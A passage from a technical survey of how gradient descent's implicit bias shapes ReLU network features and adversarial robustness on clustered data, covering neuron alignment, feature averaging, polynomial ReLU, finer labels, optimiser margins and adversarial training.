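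So v² and ‖w‖² change at the same rate, and if |v| = ‖w‖ at the start, this remains true. For a positive neuron, one with v = ‖w‖, write g = w/‖w‖ for the direction. Splitting dw/dt into a part along w and a part at right angles to it gives

d(log ‖w‖)/dt = g·a(w),

dg/dt = a(w) − (g·a(w))g.

For a negative neuron, both right-hand sides change sign. With the logistic loss, everything happens at half the speed.

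The length of w does not appear in the second equation, so a neuron of length 10^(−6) turns as fast as one of length 10^(−3). But the shorter neuron has much further to grow before it noticeably affects the output. Growth is exponential, so a neuron with starting length ε takes time proportional to log(1/ε) to grow that large. If ε is small enough, the neuron finishes turning before then.

Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly described this early alignment in 2018. They argued that the neurons can only end up near finitely many directions, which depend on the data. These directions are the local maxima of Σ_i y_i max(0, g·x_i) over unit vectors g for positive neurons, and the local minima for negative neurons. They worked in the limit ε → 0 and didn't estimate how long the alignment takes. In *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, Min, Mallada and Vidal (2023)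 added an error bound for finite ε. With n examples and h neurons, the direction equation is accurate to order εn√h until a time of order (1/n)·log(1/(ε√h)).

### One neuron among four clusters

Suppose there are four tight clusters of equal size with orthogonal centres of equal norm. Clusters 1 and 2 are positive, and clusters 3 and 4 are negative. A positive neuron starts with length ε and has components 0.5ε, 0.3ε, 0.4ε and −0.2ε along the four centres. Its remaining component is orthogonal to all four.

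The neuron is active on clusters 1, 2 and 3, so a(w) points along the first two centres and against the third. Since dw/dt is a multiple of a(w), the weight vector moves in a straight line until the set of active clusters changes. The first two components rise at the same rate as the third falls. When the third reaches zero, the neuron stops responding to cluster 3, after which only the first two components grow.

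| Stage | Components along the centres, divided by ε | Length, divided by ε | Cosine with the class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, −0.2 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Neuron leaves cluster 3 | 0.9, 0.7, 0, −0.2 | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| Later | 7.1, 6.9, 0, −0.2 | 9.9 | 0.997 |

The neuron is almost perfectly aligned with the class average once it has grown to ten times its initial length ε. If ε is 10^(−6), that is a length of only 10^(−5).

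A neuron that starts with −0.3ε along the second centre is inactive on every example from cluster 2, and only those examples could change that component. It therefore turns towards the first centre alone. With random starting weights, about a quarter of the positive neurons are active on both positive clusters, half on one and a quarter on neither. Neurons in the last group become inactive on any negative clusters they respond to, and then stop moving.

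The averaging neurons still dominate because they grow faster. Once a neuron is aligned, the logarithm of its length grows at the rate ‖a(w)‖, which is √2 times as large for a neuron that averages two clusters as for one aligned with a single cluster. By the time an averaging neuron has grown from length 10^(−6) to 1, a single-cluster neuron has reached only about 0.02. The averaging neuron then fits both clusters, and the gradient that would have enlarged the other neurons fades. Min and colleagues saw this in an experiment with two orthogonal positive points. Some neurons aligned with the first point, some with the second and some with their sum, but only those aligned with the sum grew.

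### When all neurons of a class agree

Min and colleagues study data in which examples with the same label have positive inner products and examples with opposite labels have negative ones. Orthogonal data, whose inner products are all zero, are a borderline case. When a positive neuron is about to start or stop being active on a positive example x_i, w·x_i = 0 and every term in x_i·a(w) is positive, so the neuron turns towards x_i and becomes active on it. By the same reasoning, it stops being active on negative examples and never becomes active on them again. Every neuron that starts out active on at least one example of its own class ends up active on the whole class, and then turns towards the class sum.

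They prove that all neurons reach this state, or go permanently inactive, within a time of order (log n)/√κ, where κ is the smallest cosine between any two of the vectors y_i x_i. Alignment slows as κ approaches zero. In an experiment with two positive points whose cosine was about 0.1, every neuron that stayed active joined the common group. When the cosine was 0.001, one neuron was still outside the group after 21,000 steps.

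The proof requires extremely small starting weights, of order exp(−(n log n)/√κ)/√h. For 100 examples this is below 10^(−200), even in the most favourable case of κ = 1. In practice, neurons can align from much larger starting weights. Min and colleagues trained 50 neurons to tell the MNIST digits 0 and 1 apart, starting from weights of size 10^(−6). They first subtracted the average image, which makes most pairs meet the condition on inner products. The neurons aligned well with the class sums after about 2,000 steps, and the loss began to fall after about 3,000. The alignment then weakened somewhat, perhaps because some pairs of images violate the condition.

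### Class averages after finitely many steps

*Feature Averaging* proves that gradient descent with finite steps leads neurons to point at class averages. The data are clustered like those of Frei and colleagues, with k exactly orthogonal centres μ_j and noise ξ at σ = 1. The numbers of positive and negative clusters differ by at most a constant factor. The network has H positive and H negative neurons, with output weights fixed at 1/H and −1/H. Training changes only the weight vectors and biases, using the average logistic loss.

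Fixing the output weights removes the slow start because a tiny neuron's speed no longer depends on its length. Its direction changes almost at once, and it grows from the first step. When Min and colleagues trained only the hidden layer on MNIST, they found no separate alignment phase.

Because the examples are noisy, every neuron learns from every cluster of its class. A neuron's inner product with an example is w·μ_j + w·ξ, and with random starting weights the two terms are about the same size. Some examples in a cluster therefore activate the neuron even if w·μ_j is negative. If w·μ_j is one standard deviation of w·ξ below zero, about 16% of them do. These examples add a positive multiple of μ_j to a positive neuron's weight vector, so the first step gives the neuron a positive component along every positive centre. The step also gives it a negative component along every negative centre.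 If the starting weights are small compared with this step, the neuron is then active on all positive examples. The paper's bound on the starting variance seems too loose for this argument, which would work if the same bound applied to the standard deviation.

After that, the clusters keep each other in balance. Let β_j be the coefficient of μ_j/d in the weight vector of a positive neuron. With step size η and n examples, each step increases it by

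(ηd/(nH)) Σ 1/(1 + e^(q_i)), summed over the examples i in cluster j,

where q_i = y_i N(x_i) is about β_j. If one cluster falls behind, its q_i are smaller, its terms in the sum are larger, and it catches up. All the β_j therefore stay nearly equal and eventually grow like the logarithm of the number of steps. The updates to the bias have the factor 1 instead of d, so the bias stays close to zero, far from the negative values that a robust network needs.

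The theorem covers any number of steps from order 1/η up to about exp(√k), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. With probability tending to 1, the network then has these properties:

- it labels nearly all new inputs correctly;
- every positive neuron has the weight vector β Σ μ_j/d, summed over the positive centres, with an error of o(1/√d), and the negative neurons have the same form with the negative centres;
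- a perturbation of length of order √(d/k) flips the labels of nearly all new inputs.

The error in the second property is small even compared with a single centre's share, which has length β/√d. The perturbation has the same direction as in Frei and colleagues' theorem. When there are equal numbers of positive and negative clusters, the proof uses a perturbation of length 4√(d/k), which is four times the distance from each centre to the decision boundary of an exact class-average network.

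This result shows that fragility can appear before the KKT theory applies. The main synthetic experiment in *Feature Averaging* used k = 10, d = 3,072, n = 1,000, H = 5, η = 0.001 and 100 steps. By the update rule above, β should be about 1.7 at the end, which gives an average loss of about 0.17. The margin theorem requires a loss below (ln 2)/n, or about 0.0007, yet the paper reports that the weight vectors had already become averages.

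The finite-time theorem applies to a much narrower setting than the KKT theorems. The KKT theorems allow any width and any starting point from which the loss falls below the threshold, and the centres need only be nearly orthogonal. The finite-time theorem requires H of order k, a step size of at most order 1/d², and very small starting weights. It also requires d to be at least of order k^10 and n at least of order k^7. Ignoring constants, ten clusters would require at least ten billion dimensions and ten million examples. The paper notes that these requirements may not be the tightest possible, and the experiment above is far from meeting them.

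The paper's other experiments varied one condition at a time. Neurons still pointed at class averages with up to 50,000 examples, with centres half or twice as long relative to the noise, and with centre norms ranging from 0.6 to 1.4 times the standard value. They also did so when the cosine between centres was 0.009, but this is a weak test of near-orthogonality, because random centres in 3,072 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.018.

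The paper also concludes that averaging requires small steps and small starting weights, but the evidence about starting weights is less clear than it looks. With the largest value tested, 0.001 per coordinate, a weight vector starts with length 0.055. By the estimate above, 100 steps add a learned part of length only about 0.07, so training may have been too short for the random part to become negligible.

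### Neurons that share only part of a class

When every cluster is a single point and the points are orthogonal, a neuron that starts inactive on a training point stays inactive on it, because there is no noise within the cluster to activate it. One neuron can therefore cover a whole class of r examples only if it starts active on all of them, which has probability 2^(−r). This is why Boursier and colleagues needed a width exponential in the number of examples.

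Town and colleagues analyse smaller widths, for the squared loss and in the limit of small starting weights. Each neuron first aligns with the sum of the examples of its own sign on which it is active. For labels of equal size, the logarithm of its length then grows at a rate proportional to the square root of the number of these examples. The first neuron to reach a noticeable size quickly fits all of its examples. The others turn towards those of their examples that are not yet fitted, and grow more slowly if some have already been fitted. After a long plateau in the loss, another neuron grows and fits its remaining examples.

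Each new neuron fits roughly half of the remaining examples of its sign, so about log n neurons fit nearly all of them. In one experiment, Town and colleagues trained six neurons on 64 orthogonal points with positive labels. Each neuron started with length e^(−500), and the loss stayed almost flat until about step 507,000, when the first neuron grew.

Fitting the data only requires each example to have an active neuron of the right sign. A random neuron is active on a given example and has the right sign with probability 1/4, so with 64 examples and 30 neurons, the chance that any example lacks such a neuron is at most about 1%. But it would take around 8 billion neurons to get one that is active on all 32 examples of a class and has the right sign. At realistic widths, neurons therefore learn sums over parts of a class.

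The starting weights matter too. Town and colleagues compared small starting weights with PyTorch's defaults on 32 orthogonal points. As the width increased, the squared norm of the trained network approached the minimum with small starting weights but kept rising with the default ones. Sharing neurons makes a small norm possible, so the networks with default weights presumably shared neurons less efficiently. The experiment did not measure robustness. The margin theorem doesn't apply with the squared loss, because training stops once the network fits the data.

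These results also bear on Min and Vidal's conjecture that a wide enough network, trained by gradient flow from small random weights, ends up close to a multiple of the class-average classifier. *Feature Averaging* proves a version of this for fixed output weights and noise vectors about as long as the cluster centres, whereas the conjecture concerns tight clusters and networks with both layers trained. Almost all examples in a tight cluster activate the same neurons, as if the cluster were one point, so the width required for the conjecture to hold may grow exponentially with the number of clusters.

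For robustness, however, it matters little whether neurons average over the whole class. The earlier slope calculation for networks B and C extends to any network without biases on k noise-free orthogonal clusters, half with each label, in which each neuron covers a separate group of s clusters and the output at every centre is +1 or −1. The distance from each centre to the boundary is then

√(d/(s + k/2)).

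With one neuron per class, s = k/2 and the distance is √(d/k). With one neuron per cluster, s = 1 and the distance is √(2d/(k + 2)), which is less than √2 times the first distance. Both distances shrink relative to √d as the number of clusters grows.

So averaging describes well what neurons learn from small starting weights, but it explains only a small part of the fragility. Most of the fragility comes from the lack of negative biases, as in the comparison with network A.

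### Training with finer labels

*Feature Averaging* also shows that more detailed labels can lead gradient descent to a robust network. Instead of only +1 or −1, each training example has a label for its cluster. The network has k outputs f_1, …, f_k, and each is the average of a few ReLU neurons without biases. The softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities,

p_j = e^(f_j) / Σ_l e^(f_l),

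and training minimises the average of −log p_j, where j is the correct cluster. To obtain a binary label, one adds up the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracts those of the negative ones.

The finer labels change which examples push a neuron in which direction. At the start of training, all the predicted probabilities are about 1/k. An example from cluster j therefore raises f_j with weight 1 − 1/k, and an example from any other cluster lowers it with weight 1/k, even if both clusters have the same binary label. As a result, the neurons of output j gain a large component along μ_j and soon become inactive on the other clusters. The paper proves that, under the same assumptions as before, their weight vectors approach a multiple of μ_j. The binary classifier is then √d-robust on new inputs.

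Softmax replaces the negative biases. When the outputs are large, the leading cluster's probability exceeds the combined probability of many clusters with slightly raised outputs. This requires the leading output to exceed about log k, which may be why the theorem requires more steps than before, at least on the order of k^8/η.

The finer labels don't force this outcome. *Feature Averaging* constructs a network in which output j has a single neuron, whose weight vector is μ_j plus the sum of all centres of the same class. At the centre of cluster j, this output is 2d, the other outputs of the same class are d, and those of the opposite class are zero. The network therefore identifies clusters almost perfectly and has a tiny loss. But changing the input by order √(d/k) flips its binary labels. Gradient descent from small weights avoids this solution, so its implicit bias favours robustness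 here.

The paper compared neurons' weight vectors with the centres to see which directions neurons learn. On the synthetic data, neurons trained with two labels had nearly equal cosines with all five centres of their class, whereas neurons trained with ten labels each matched one centre. The paper found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, with the first five classes grouped under one label and the last five under another. In that test, only a small ReLU network was trained, on top of an image network (ResNet18) that had already learned CIFAR-10, and each class's average features served as its centre. The earlier training had already separated the classes, so the result concerns only the last layers.

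The robustness tests used the synthetic data, MNIST with even and odd digits as the two labels, and a two-label version of CIFAR-10 made the same way. For each image collection, ResNet18 was trained from scratch once with two labels and once with ten. The attacks used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the loss while keeping the total change within a chosen Euclidean length. On all three datasets, the networks trained with ten labels kept a higher accuracy as the allowed change grew.

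These tests did not use the classifier in the theorem, however. To get a binary label from the ten-label network, the authors added and subtracted the raw outputs instead of the probabilities. If each neuron matches one centre exactly, this gives the network without biases described above, with s = 1. For the synthetic data, without noise, the distances to the boundary would be:

| Classifier | Formula | Distance for k = 10, d = 3,072 |
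|---|---|---|
| Two labels, class averages | √(d/k) | 17.5 |
| Ten labels, raw outputs, as in the tests | √(2d/(k + 2)) | 22.6 |
| Ten labels, probabilities, with large outputs | √(d/2) | 39.2 |

The benefit of finer labels may therefore be larger than the tests show. Comparing probabilities would nearly double the distance on the synthetic data without any extra training.

Adversarial training can make a network more robust without finer labels by training it on attacked inputs instead of the original ones. On the synthetic data, with 100 neurons instead of 10, it worked best with attacks of length 40, about half the distance between two centres. The neurons then partly specialised in single clusters, though less clearly than with ten labels. The network was much more robust than one trained normally with two labels, but slightly less robust than the ten-label network.

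## Which changes to the network or its training give robust solutions?

Finer labels and attacked inputs both made networks more robust on clustered data, but both change what the network trains on. In 2024, Min and Vidal proposed keeping the data and the loss and changing only the activation. Their network is

f_p(x) = Σ_j v_j [max(0, w_j·x)]^p / ‖w_j‖^(p−1),

with p ≥ 1 and no biases. They call the activation polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, and p = 1 gives an ordinary ReLU network.

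For an input of length 1, w·x = ‖w‖ cos(x, w), where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between x and w. Substituting this into p − 1 of the p factors gives

[max(0, w·x)]^p / ‖w‖^(p−1) = max(0, w·x) · cos^(p−1)(x, w).

A neuron that points at the input therefore responds as a ReLU neuron would, and any other neuron responds less than its ReLU equivalent. At p = 3, a neuron at 60 degrees to the input gives a quarter of the ReLU response. A neuron pointing at the average of 50 orthogonal clusters has a cosine of 1/√50 ≈ 0.14 with each centre, so it gives a fiftieth of the ReLU response.

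Dividing by ‖w_j‖^(p−1) keeps the network homogeneous of degree L = 2. Gradient flow on the exponential or logistic loss therefore still tends towards KKT points of the margin problem, but maximizing the margin now favours different neurons.

### The margin and the direction of the neurons

Min and Vidal use K clusters whose centres are orthogonal unit vectors. The noise has standard deviation α/√d in each coordinate, so the noise vector has length about α. We first consider the centres alone, half with each label.

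A neuron with balanced layers adds 2|v|‖w‖ to ‖θ‖², and its output at a centre is v‖w‖cos^p. One neuron per cluster, with output +1 or −1 at its own centre, gives ‖θ‖² = 2K for every p. One neuron per class has a cosine of √(2/K) with each centre of its class, so it needs |v|‖w‖ = (K/2)^(p/2), and the two together give ‖θ‖² = 4(K/2)^(p/2). For K = 100:

| p | ‖θ‖² with one neuron per cluster | ‖θ‖² with one neuron per class |
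|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 28 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 1,414 |

Sharing a neuron between clusters lowers the required norm when p < 2 and raises it when p > 2. When p ≥ 2, no arrangement has a smaller norm than one neuron per cluster, because the squared cosines between a neuron and orthogonal centres add up to at most 1, and so do the higher powers. A neuron can therefore contribute a total output of at most |v|‖w‖ over all centres of its class, while the K centres together require a total of K.

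However, the class-average network is still a KKT point for p > 2. With balanced layers, it meets all the conditions with λ = (K/2)^(p/2−1) for every centre. Its decision boundary is the same as at p = 1, because raising both neurons' responses to the same power doesn't change which is larger. So these data have both a robust and a fragile KKT point, and which one the network reaches depends on the path training takes.

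Small starting weights lead away from the fragile one. Write c_k for the cosine between a positive neuron and centre k. While the weights are tiny, each positive centre pulls the neuron with strength p·c_k^(p−1). For two positive centres on which the neuron is active, this gives

d/dt log(c_1/c_2) = p(c_1^(p−2) − c_2^(p−2)).

Suppose c_1 is the larger cosine. At p = 1 (ReLU), the right-hand side is negative, so the cosines become equal and the neuron turns towards the average. At p = 2, their ratio stays constant. At p = 3, the ratio grows, and the neuron ends up at the centre it was closest to. For example, if the cosines are 0.5 and 0.3, the pulls on the neuron are 0.75 and 0.27 at p = 3, but equal with ReLU.

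Min and Vidal prove a version of this for training on the exact centres. A positive neuron near the class average turns further towards it when p = 1 and away from it when p ≥ 3. They also warn that p cannot be too large, because neurons then respond to almost nothing and their gradients vanish.

### How robust the two classifiers are

Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper compares two classifiers that Min and Vidal construct by hand. The class-average classifier is

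F(x) = max(0, Σ_+ μ_k·x) − max(0, Σ_− μ_k·x),

where the sums run over the positive and the negative centres. The per-cluster classifier is

F^(p)(x) = Σ_+ [max(0, μ_k·x)]^p − Σ_− [max(0, μ_k·x)]^p.

For any ρ > 0, an attack of length (1 + ρ)/√K along the difference of the two class sums fools F on nearly all new inputs. For p ≥ 2 and any small δ > 0, F^(p) resists every attack of length (√2 − δ)/2 on nearly all new inputs. Both results require d/α² to be much larger than K² log K when K is large. With K = 100 clusters, F fails at a radius of about 0.1, while F^(p) is robust up to about 0.71. K² log K is then about 46,000, so the dimension d must be far above 46,000 for α = 1 and far above 460 for α = 0.1.

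Without noise, the second radius takes only a few lines to derive. Starting from a positive centre, suppose the attack lowers the input's component along that centre by a and raises its components along the negative centres by amounts b_k. The output stays positive as long as

(1 − a)^p > Σ b_k^p.

For p ≥ 2, the sum on the right is at most the p-th power of the Euclidean length of the b's. The attack therefore succeeds only if this length reaches 1 − a. The shortest successful attack has a = 1/2 and a single b_k = 1/2, so its length is √2/2.

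At p = 1 the b's simply add up, so an attacker gains by spreading the change over all the negative clusters. This is the weakness of network B, which had one ReLU neuron for each example. The boundary distances for 100 noise-free clusters, half with each label, are:

| Directions of the neurons | p = 1 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Single clusters | 0.14 | 0.71 |

The robustness requires both that each neuron learn a single cluster, which is Min and Vidal's explanation, and that the higher power suppress the small responses of all the other neurons, as negative biases do in network A. A ReLU network without biases gains little from learning single clusters alone.

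No classifier can be robust to attacks longer than √2/2 on these data. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) shows that attacks of length √2/2 fool every classifier on at least a fraction min(K_1, K_2)/K of inputs, where K_1 and K_2 are the numbers of positive and negative clusters. Adding the same noise to a positive centre and a negative one gives two inputs that are √2 apart. An attacker can move either input to their midpoint, where any label the classifier gives is wrong for one of the two.

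### What gradient flow provably finds

In the 2024 paper, Min and Vidal conjecture but do not prove that gradient flow finds F^(p), up to a positive factor, for p from 3 up to some limit, if the clusters are tight, the network is wide and the random starting weights are small. In the supporting experiment, they trained 2,000 neurons on 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions. With p = 3, the neurons that contributed most to the output matched single clusters, and with p = 1 they matched class averages.

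The 2025 paper proves convergence for every p > 2. Its Theorem 1 covers gradient flow on a training set with equally many examples from each cluster. With high probability, the trained network differs from F^(p) by at most order α² on the whole unit sphere, ignoring logarithms, when the noise length α is small enough. It then resists attacks of length

√2/2 − O(α^(2/p)),

again ignoring logarithms, on nearly all new inputs. That is close to the best possible radius for very tight clusters.

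Min and Vidal write that this fully proves their conjecture for p > 2, but the theorem differs from the conjecture in three ways:

- It uses the squared loss, whereas the conjecture concerns the exponential and logistic losses. The early turning of the neurons is the same for all three, but the later growth is harder to analyse for the other two.
- It describes the network during a finite period of training and not in the limit. This period gets longer as the clusters get tighter.
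- Each neuron that is active on some centre of its class must start clearly closer in angle to one such centre than to the others, and every centre must have at least one such neuron. Random starting weights don't provide this gap, because their cosines with all the centres are only of order 1/√d.

The starting weights must also be extremely small, of order α^(8K) up to logarithmic factors. With K = 10 clusters and α = 0.1, that is about 10^(−80).

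Experiments suggest that these conditions are stricter than necessary. Min and Vidal started from random weights of scale 10^(−7), with 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions and α = 0.1, and the network still approached F^(p). The neurons aligned more slowly than when their starting directions were moved 5% of the way towards a centre. Width is much less of a problem than for neurons that average a whole class of orthogonal points. With 50 clusters in each class, about 920 random neurons give a 99% probability that every cluster has a neuron of the right sign closest to it.

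A further experiment used 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions, with 200 neurons. Polynomial ReLU with p = 3 came close to the best possible robustness. An ordinary ReLU network did not, and neither did a four-layer network, a network with the smooth activation tanh or a linear classifier. So adding depth does not solve the problem, and changing the activation does so only for some activations.

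Without the division by ‖w_j‖^(p−1), the network can still represent exactly the same functions, since v_j can absorb the missing factor, but training again failed to find a robust one. It may have failed because the network with one neuron per cluster no longer has the largest margin. A neuron's output is now v‖w‖^p cos^p, and the smallest squared norm that achieves a given value of v‖w‖^p grows only as that value to the power 2/(p + 1). For p = 3 and these 20 clusters, the squared norm is 20 units with one neuron per cluster but only about 11 units with one neuron per class. This difference does not by itself determine where gradient descent ends up.

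Polynomial ReLU also failed when the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.01, which gives each weight vector a starting length of about 22 in 2,000 dimensions. Min and Vidal link the failure to earlier work on data that lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. Training hardly changes the parts of the weights perpendicular to that subspace, so they stay large and random, and an attacker can exploit them.

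### Tests on images

Min and Vidal tested the activation on MNIST with 500 neurons, the Adam optimiser and ordinary-sized random starting weights. They subtracted the average image from the data and scaled each result to length 1. This scaling matters because a neuron's response grows like ‖x‖^p. The table shows the accuracy on the ten digits, averaged over five runs, with attacks computed on the original pixels:

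| Attack | ReLU (p = 1) | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Each pixel changes by up to 0.05 | 51.2% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| Each pixel changes by up to 0.1 | 4.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
| Euclidean length 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| Euclidean length 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 23.9% |
| Sum of absolute changes 5 | 50.0% | 74.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
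| Sum of absolute changes 10 | 9.8% | 29.4% | 35.4% | 40.2% |

The gain is large for all three ways of measuring an attack, and accuracy on clean images barely drops. But the networks are still far from robust, because even at p = 4 an attack of Euclidean length 2 makes the network misclassify three quarters of the images.

The theory doesn't explain this gain. The starting weights were not small, and each digit was its own class, so no class combined several labelled groups. In a related test, the network had to tell even digits from odd ones, which makes each digit a natural cluster. Polynomial ReLU was again more robust, but its neurons did not learn individual digits. Min and Vidal found that the hidden neurons' responses to different images were more varied, and they conjecture that this variety makes the network more robust.

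They also used features from ResNet152, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, to classify the Caltech256 photographs. They merged the 256 classes into 10 arbitrary groups. The features of each class do form clusters, and larger p gave higher accuracy and more robustness. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) seek guaranteed robustness from the same idea in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*.

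### Other optimisers and their margins

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given Euclidean length. Measuring the length differently gives other steepest descent methods. In sign descent, the length is the largest change to any parameter, so every parameter moves by the same amount and only the signs of the gradient matter. In coordinate descent, the length is the sum of the absolute changes, so only the parameter with the largest gradient moves.

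Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, extend the margin theorem to all of these methods in the limit of small steps. Once the summed exponential loss is below 1, a smoothed version of

min over i of y_i N(x_i) / ‖θ‖^L

never decreases, where ‖θ‖ is now the norm that defines the method. Every limit point of the direction θ/‖θ‖ is a KKT direction of the problem of minimising ½‖θ‖² in that norm, subject to y_i N(x_i) ≥ 1.

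For linear classifiers, each of these margins is a boundary distance, but for a different kind of perturbation:

| Method | Parameter norm in the margin | Perturbation size that the linear classifier resists best |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean length | Euclidean length |
| Sign descent | Largest absolute value | Sum of absolute changes |
| Coordinate descent | Sum of absolute values | Largest change to one coordinate |

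With hidden neurons this link does not hold, just as it does not for gradient descent. Networks B and C from the section on larger margins show that changing the norm need not help. If both networks have 100 neurons, so that C has 50 copies of each of its two neurons, B's margin is 10 and C's is 500 under the largest-value norm. Under the sum-of-absolute-values norm, C with its original two neurons again has 50 times B's margin. In this example, both norms favour shared neurons more strongly than the Euclidean norm, which favoured C by a factor of only about 7. These factors depend on the inputs lying along the coordinate axes.

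*The Implicit Bias for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2020) proves that a version of Adam converges to KKT points of the Euclidean margin problem, as gradient descent does. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size, which makes it resemble sign descent, but it also adds a small constant to the denominator. When the gradients have become tiny, this constant dominates and Adam behaves like gradient descent.

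Tsilivis and colleagues observed both stages with Adam on two MNIST digits. After the network fit the training data, the margin that sign descent raises first increased, then slowly fell as the Euclidean margin began to increase. The second stage began only once the loss was below 10^(−7), so ordinary training would probably stop before reaching it. The fragility theorems for Euclidean KKT points therefore don't directly describe a typical run of Adam.

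That does not make networks trained with Adam robust. Tsilivis and colleagues measured margins and accuracy but did not attack their networks. Min and Vidal did attack a ReLU network trained with Adam on MNIST, and its accuracy fell to 9.8% when the absolute changes to each image summed to 10. For linear classifiers, sign descent gives the best robustness to this kind of perturbation.

Sign descent does move the boundary further from the data in one setting. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies two positive clusters and one negative cluster, with an unlimited number of examples, fixed output weights and a loss that is linear in the network's output. In one example, the positive centres are at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3) and the negative centre is at (−0.375, 0). Gradient flow aligns all neurons with the first axis and produces the straight boundary x_1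 = 0. Sign descent also uses the second coordinate, and for a wide network its boundary is the bent line 3x_1 + |x_2| = 0.

The smallest distance from a centre to the boundary is 0.225 for gradient flow and 0.308 for sign descent, and the best possible value is 0.335. This gain is for Euclidean perturbations in two dimensions, and the proof does not cover many orthogonal clusters. Vasudeva and colleagues also found that Adam outperformed stochastic gradient descent on six benchmarks with misleading features, including image and text benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure accuracy when the data change, not resistance to an attacker.

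### Training on perturbed inputs

If adversarial training may change each input by a length of up to r, example i counts through its worst case,

q_i(θ) = min over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of y_i N(x_i + δ).

Multiplying all parameters by α > 0 multiplies N by α² at every input, so it also multiplies this minimum by α² and leaves the worst perturbation unchanged. The argument that the margin rises uses only this scaling property and some technical regularity. It therefore carries over if training always finds the worst perturbation. Once the loss on the perturbed inputs is below the usual threshold, gradient flow tends towards KKT points of

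minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i N(x_i + δ) ≥ 1 for every i and every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

The norm is the same as before, but the constraints now keep every training input more than r from the boundary. The failure on training inputs cannot occur when r is of order √d for inputs of norm √d, or of constant order for inputs of norm 1. For orthogonal inputs of norm √d, a rescaled version of network A meets the constraints for every r < √d/2.

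The new constraints also allow negative biases, which ordinary training rules out at KKT points on orthogonal inputs. A perturbed negative example can have a component along a positive centre, so it can activate the neuron that points toward that centre. Lowering that neuron's bias then reduces the loss.

For tight clusters, the robustness also extends to new inputs. With unit-norm centres, a new input is typically about √2·α from a training example in its cluster, so it is at least about r − √2·α from the decision boundary. For r = 0.4 and α = 0.1, this distance is about 0.26.

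This does not make a linear classifier more robust. The worst perturbation lowers y(w·x) by r‖w‖, so the constraint becomes y_i(w·x_i) − r‖w‖ ≥ 1. The shortest w that satisfies it has the same direction as the ordinary support vector machine's weight vector. On 100 orthogonal clusters with equal numbers of each label, the boundary stays at distance 0.1, and no linear classifier meets the constraints for a larger r. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) uses this form of the loss to study when gradient flow reaches the best robust classifier, and its model is also linear in the input it classifies.

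The argument for ReLU networks is missing two steps. First, the proof above takes the worst perturbation as given, but a real attack may miss it, and then the network satisfies the constraints only for the perturbations that the attack found. Second, training may not get below the threshold when r is large. For instance, the attacks in the clustered experiment of *Feature Averaging* had length 40, slightly more than √(d/2) ≈ 39.2, the most that any classifier can withstand on new inputs from those clusters.

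The choice of optimiser may matter more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Tsilivis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the robustness of adversarially trained deep networks on new data depended on which steepest descent method was used to train them.

| Change | Guarantee | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial ReLU with p > 2 | Near-optimal Euclidean radius on tight orthogonal clusters, for the squared loss and special starting weights | Near-optimal on synthetic clusters; on MNIST, 63.7% instead of 4.0% under pixel changes of 0.1 (p = 4) | Inputs need scaling; on clusters, starting weights must be small |
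| A label for each cluster | √d-robust on orthogonal clusters after finitely many steps | More robust on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Someone must identify and label the clusters |
| Sign descent, coordinate descent or Adam | A different margin, which is a boundary distance only for linear classifiers | Larger boundary distance in a two-dimensional example; an Adam-trained ReLU network is fragile on MNIST | Little or no extra computation |
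| Adversarial training | Radius r at the training inputs, if the loss under the worst perturbations falls below the threshold | More robust on synthetic clusters, with partly specialised neurons | About eleven gradient computations per step for a ten-step attack; r and the type of perturbation must be chosen in advance |

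## Can the same bias give robustness, and how soon?

Smorodinsky and colleagues study a case in which maximising the parameter-space margin leads to the most robust classifier possible, but gradient descent approaches that classifier very slowly.

### Data on which the bias helps

The case is the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, with a negative example at x = −1 and a positive one at x = 1. Its general form is

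N(x) = max(0, w_1x + b_1) − max(0, w_2x + b_2),

where only the hidden layer is trainable. If the average exponential loss falls below 1/2, gradient flow converges in direction to the KKT point checked earlier, with w_1 = 1/2, w_2 = −1/2 and both biases equal to 1/2. The decision boundary is then at 0, the most robust place.

This is the only KKT direction. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove it by checking 121 combinations of activation patterns, but a shorter argument works. By the KKT formulas for w_1 and b_1, the first neuron's pre-activation at x = −1 is −2λσ', where λ and σ' are the multiplier and the ReLU slope for that example. Since λ and σ' are nonnegative, the pre-activation cannot be positive. It cannot be negative either, because then σ' would be 0, which would make the pre-activation 0. The first neuron therefore has its kink exactly at −1. By the same reasoning, the second has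 its kink at 1, and the required outputs of 1 and −1 then determine all four parameters.

The good result depends on where the examples lie. If the positive example is at 3 instead of 1, the only KKT direction is that of

N(x) = max(0, 0.3x + 0.1) − max(0, −0.5x + 0.5).

The network's boundary is at 0.5, although the midpoint between the examples is 1. The smallest distance from an example to the boundary is therefore 1.5, while a boundary at the midpoint would make it 2. The position of the origin matters because the biases count towards the norm. Networks on clustered data are fragile because an attacker can combine small changes to many input coordinates, which is impossible here because there is only one coordinate.

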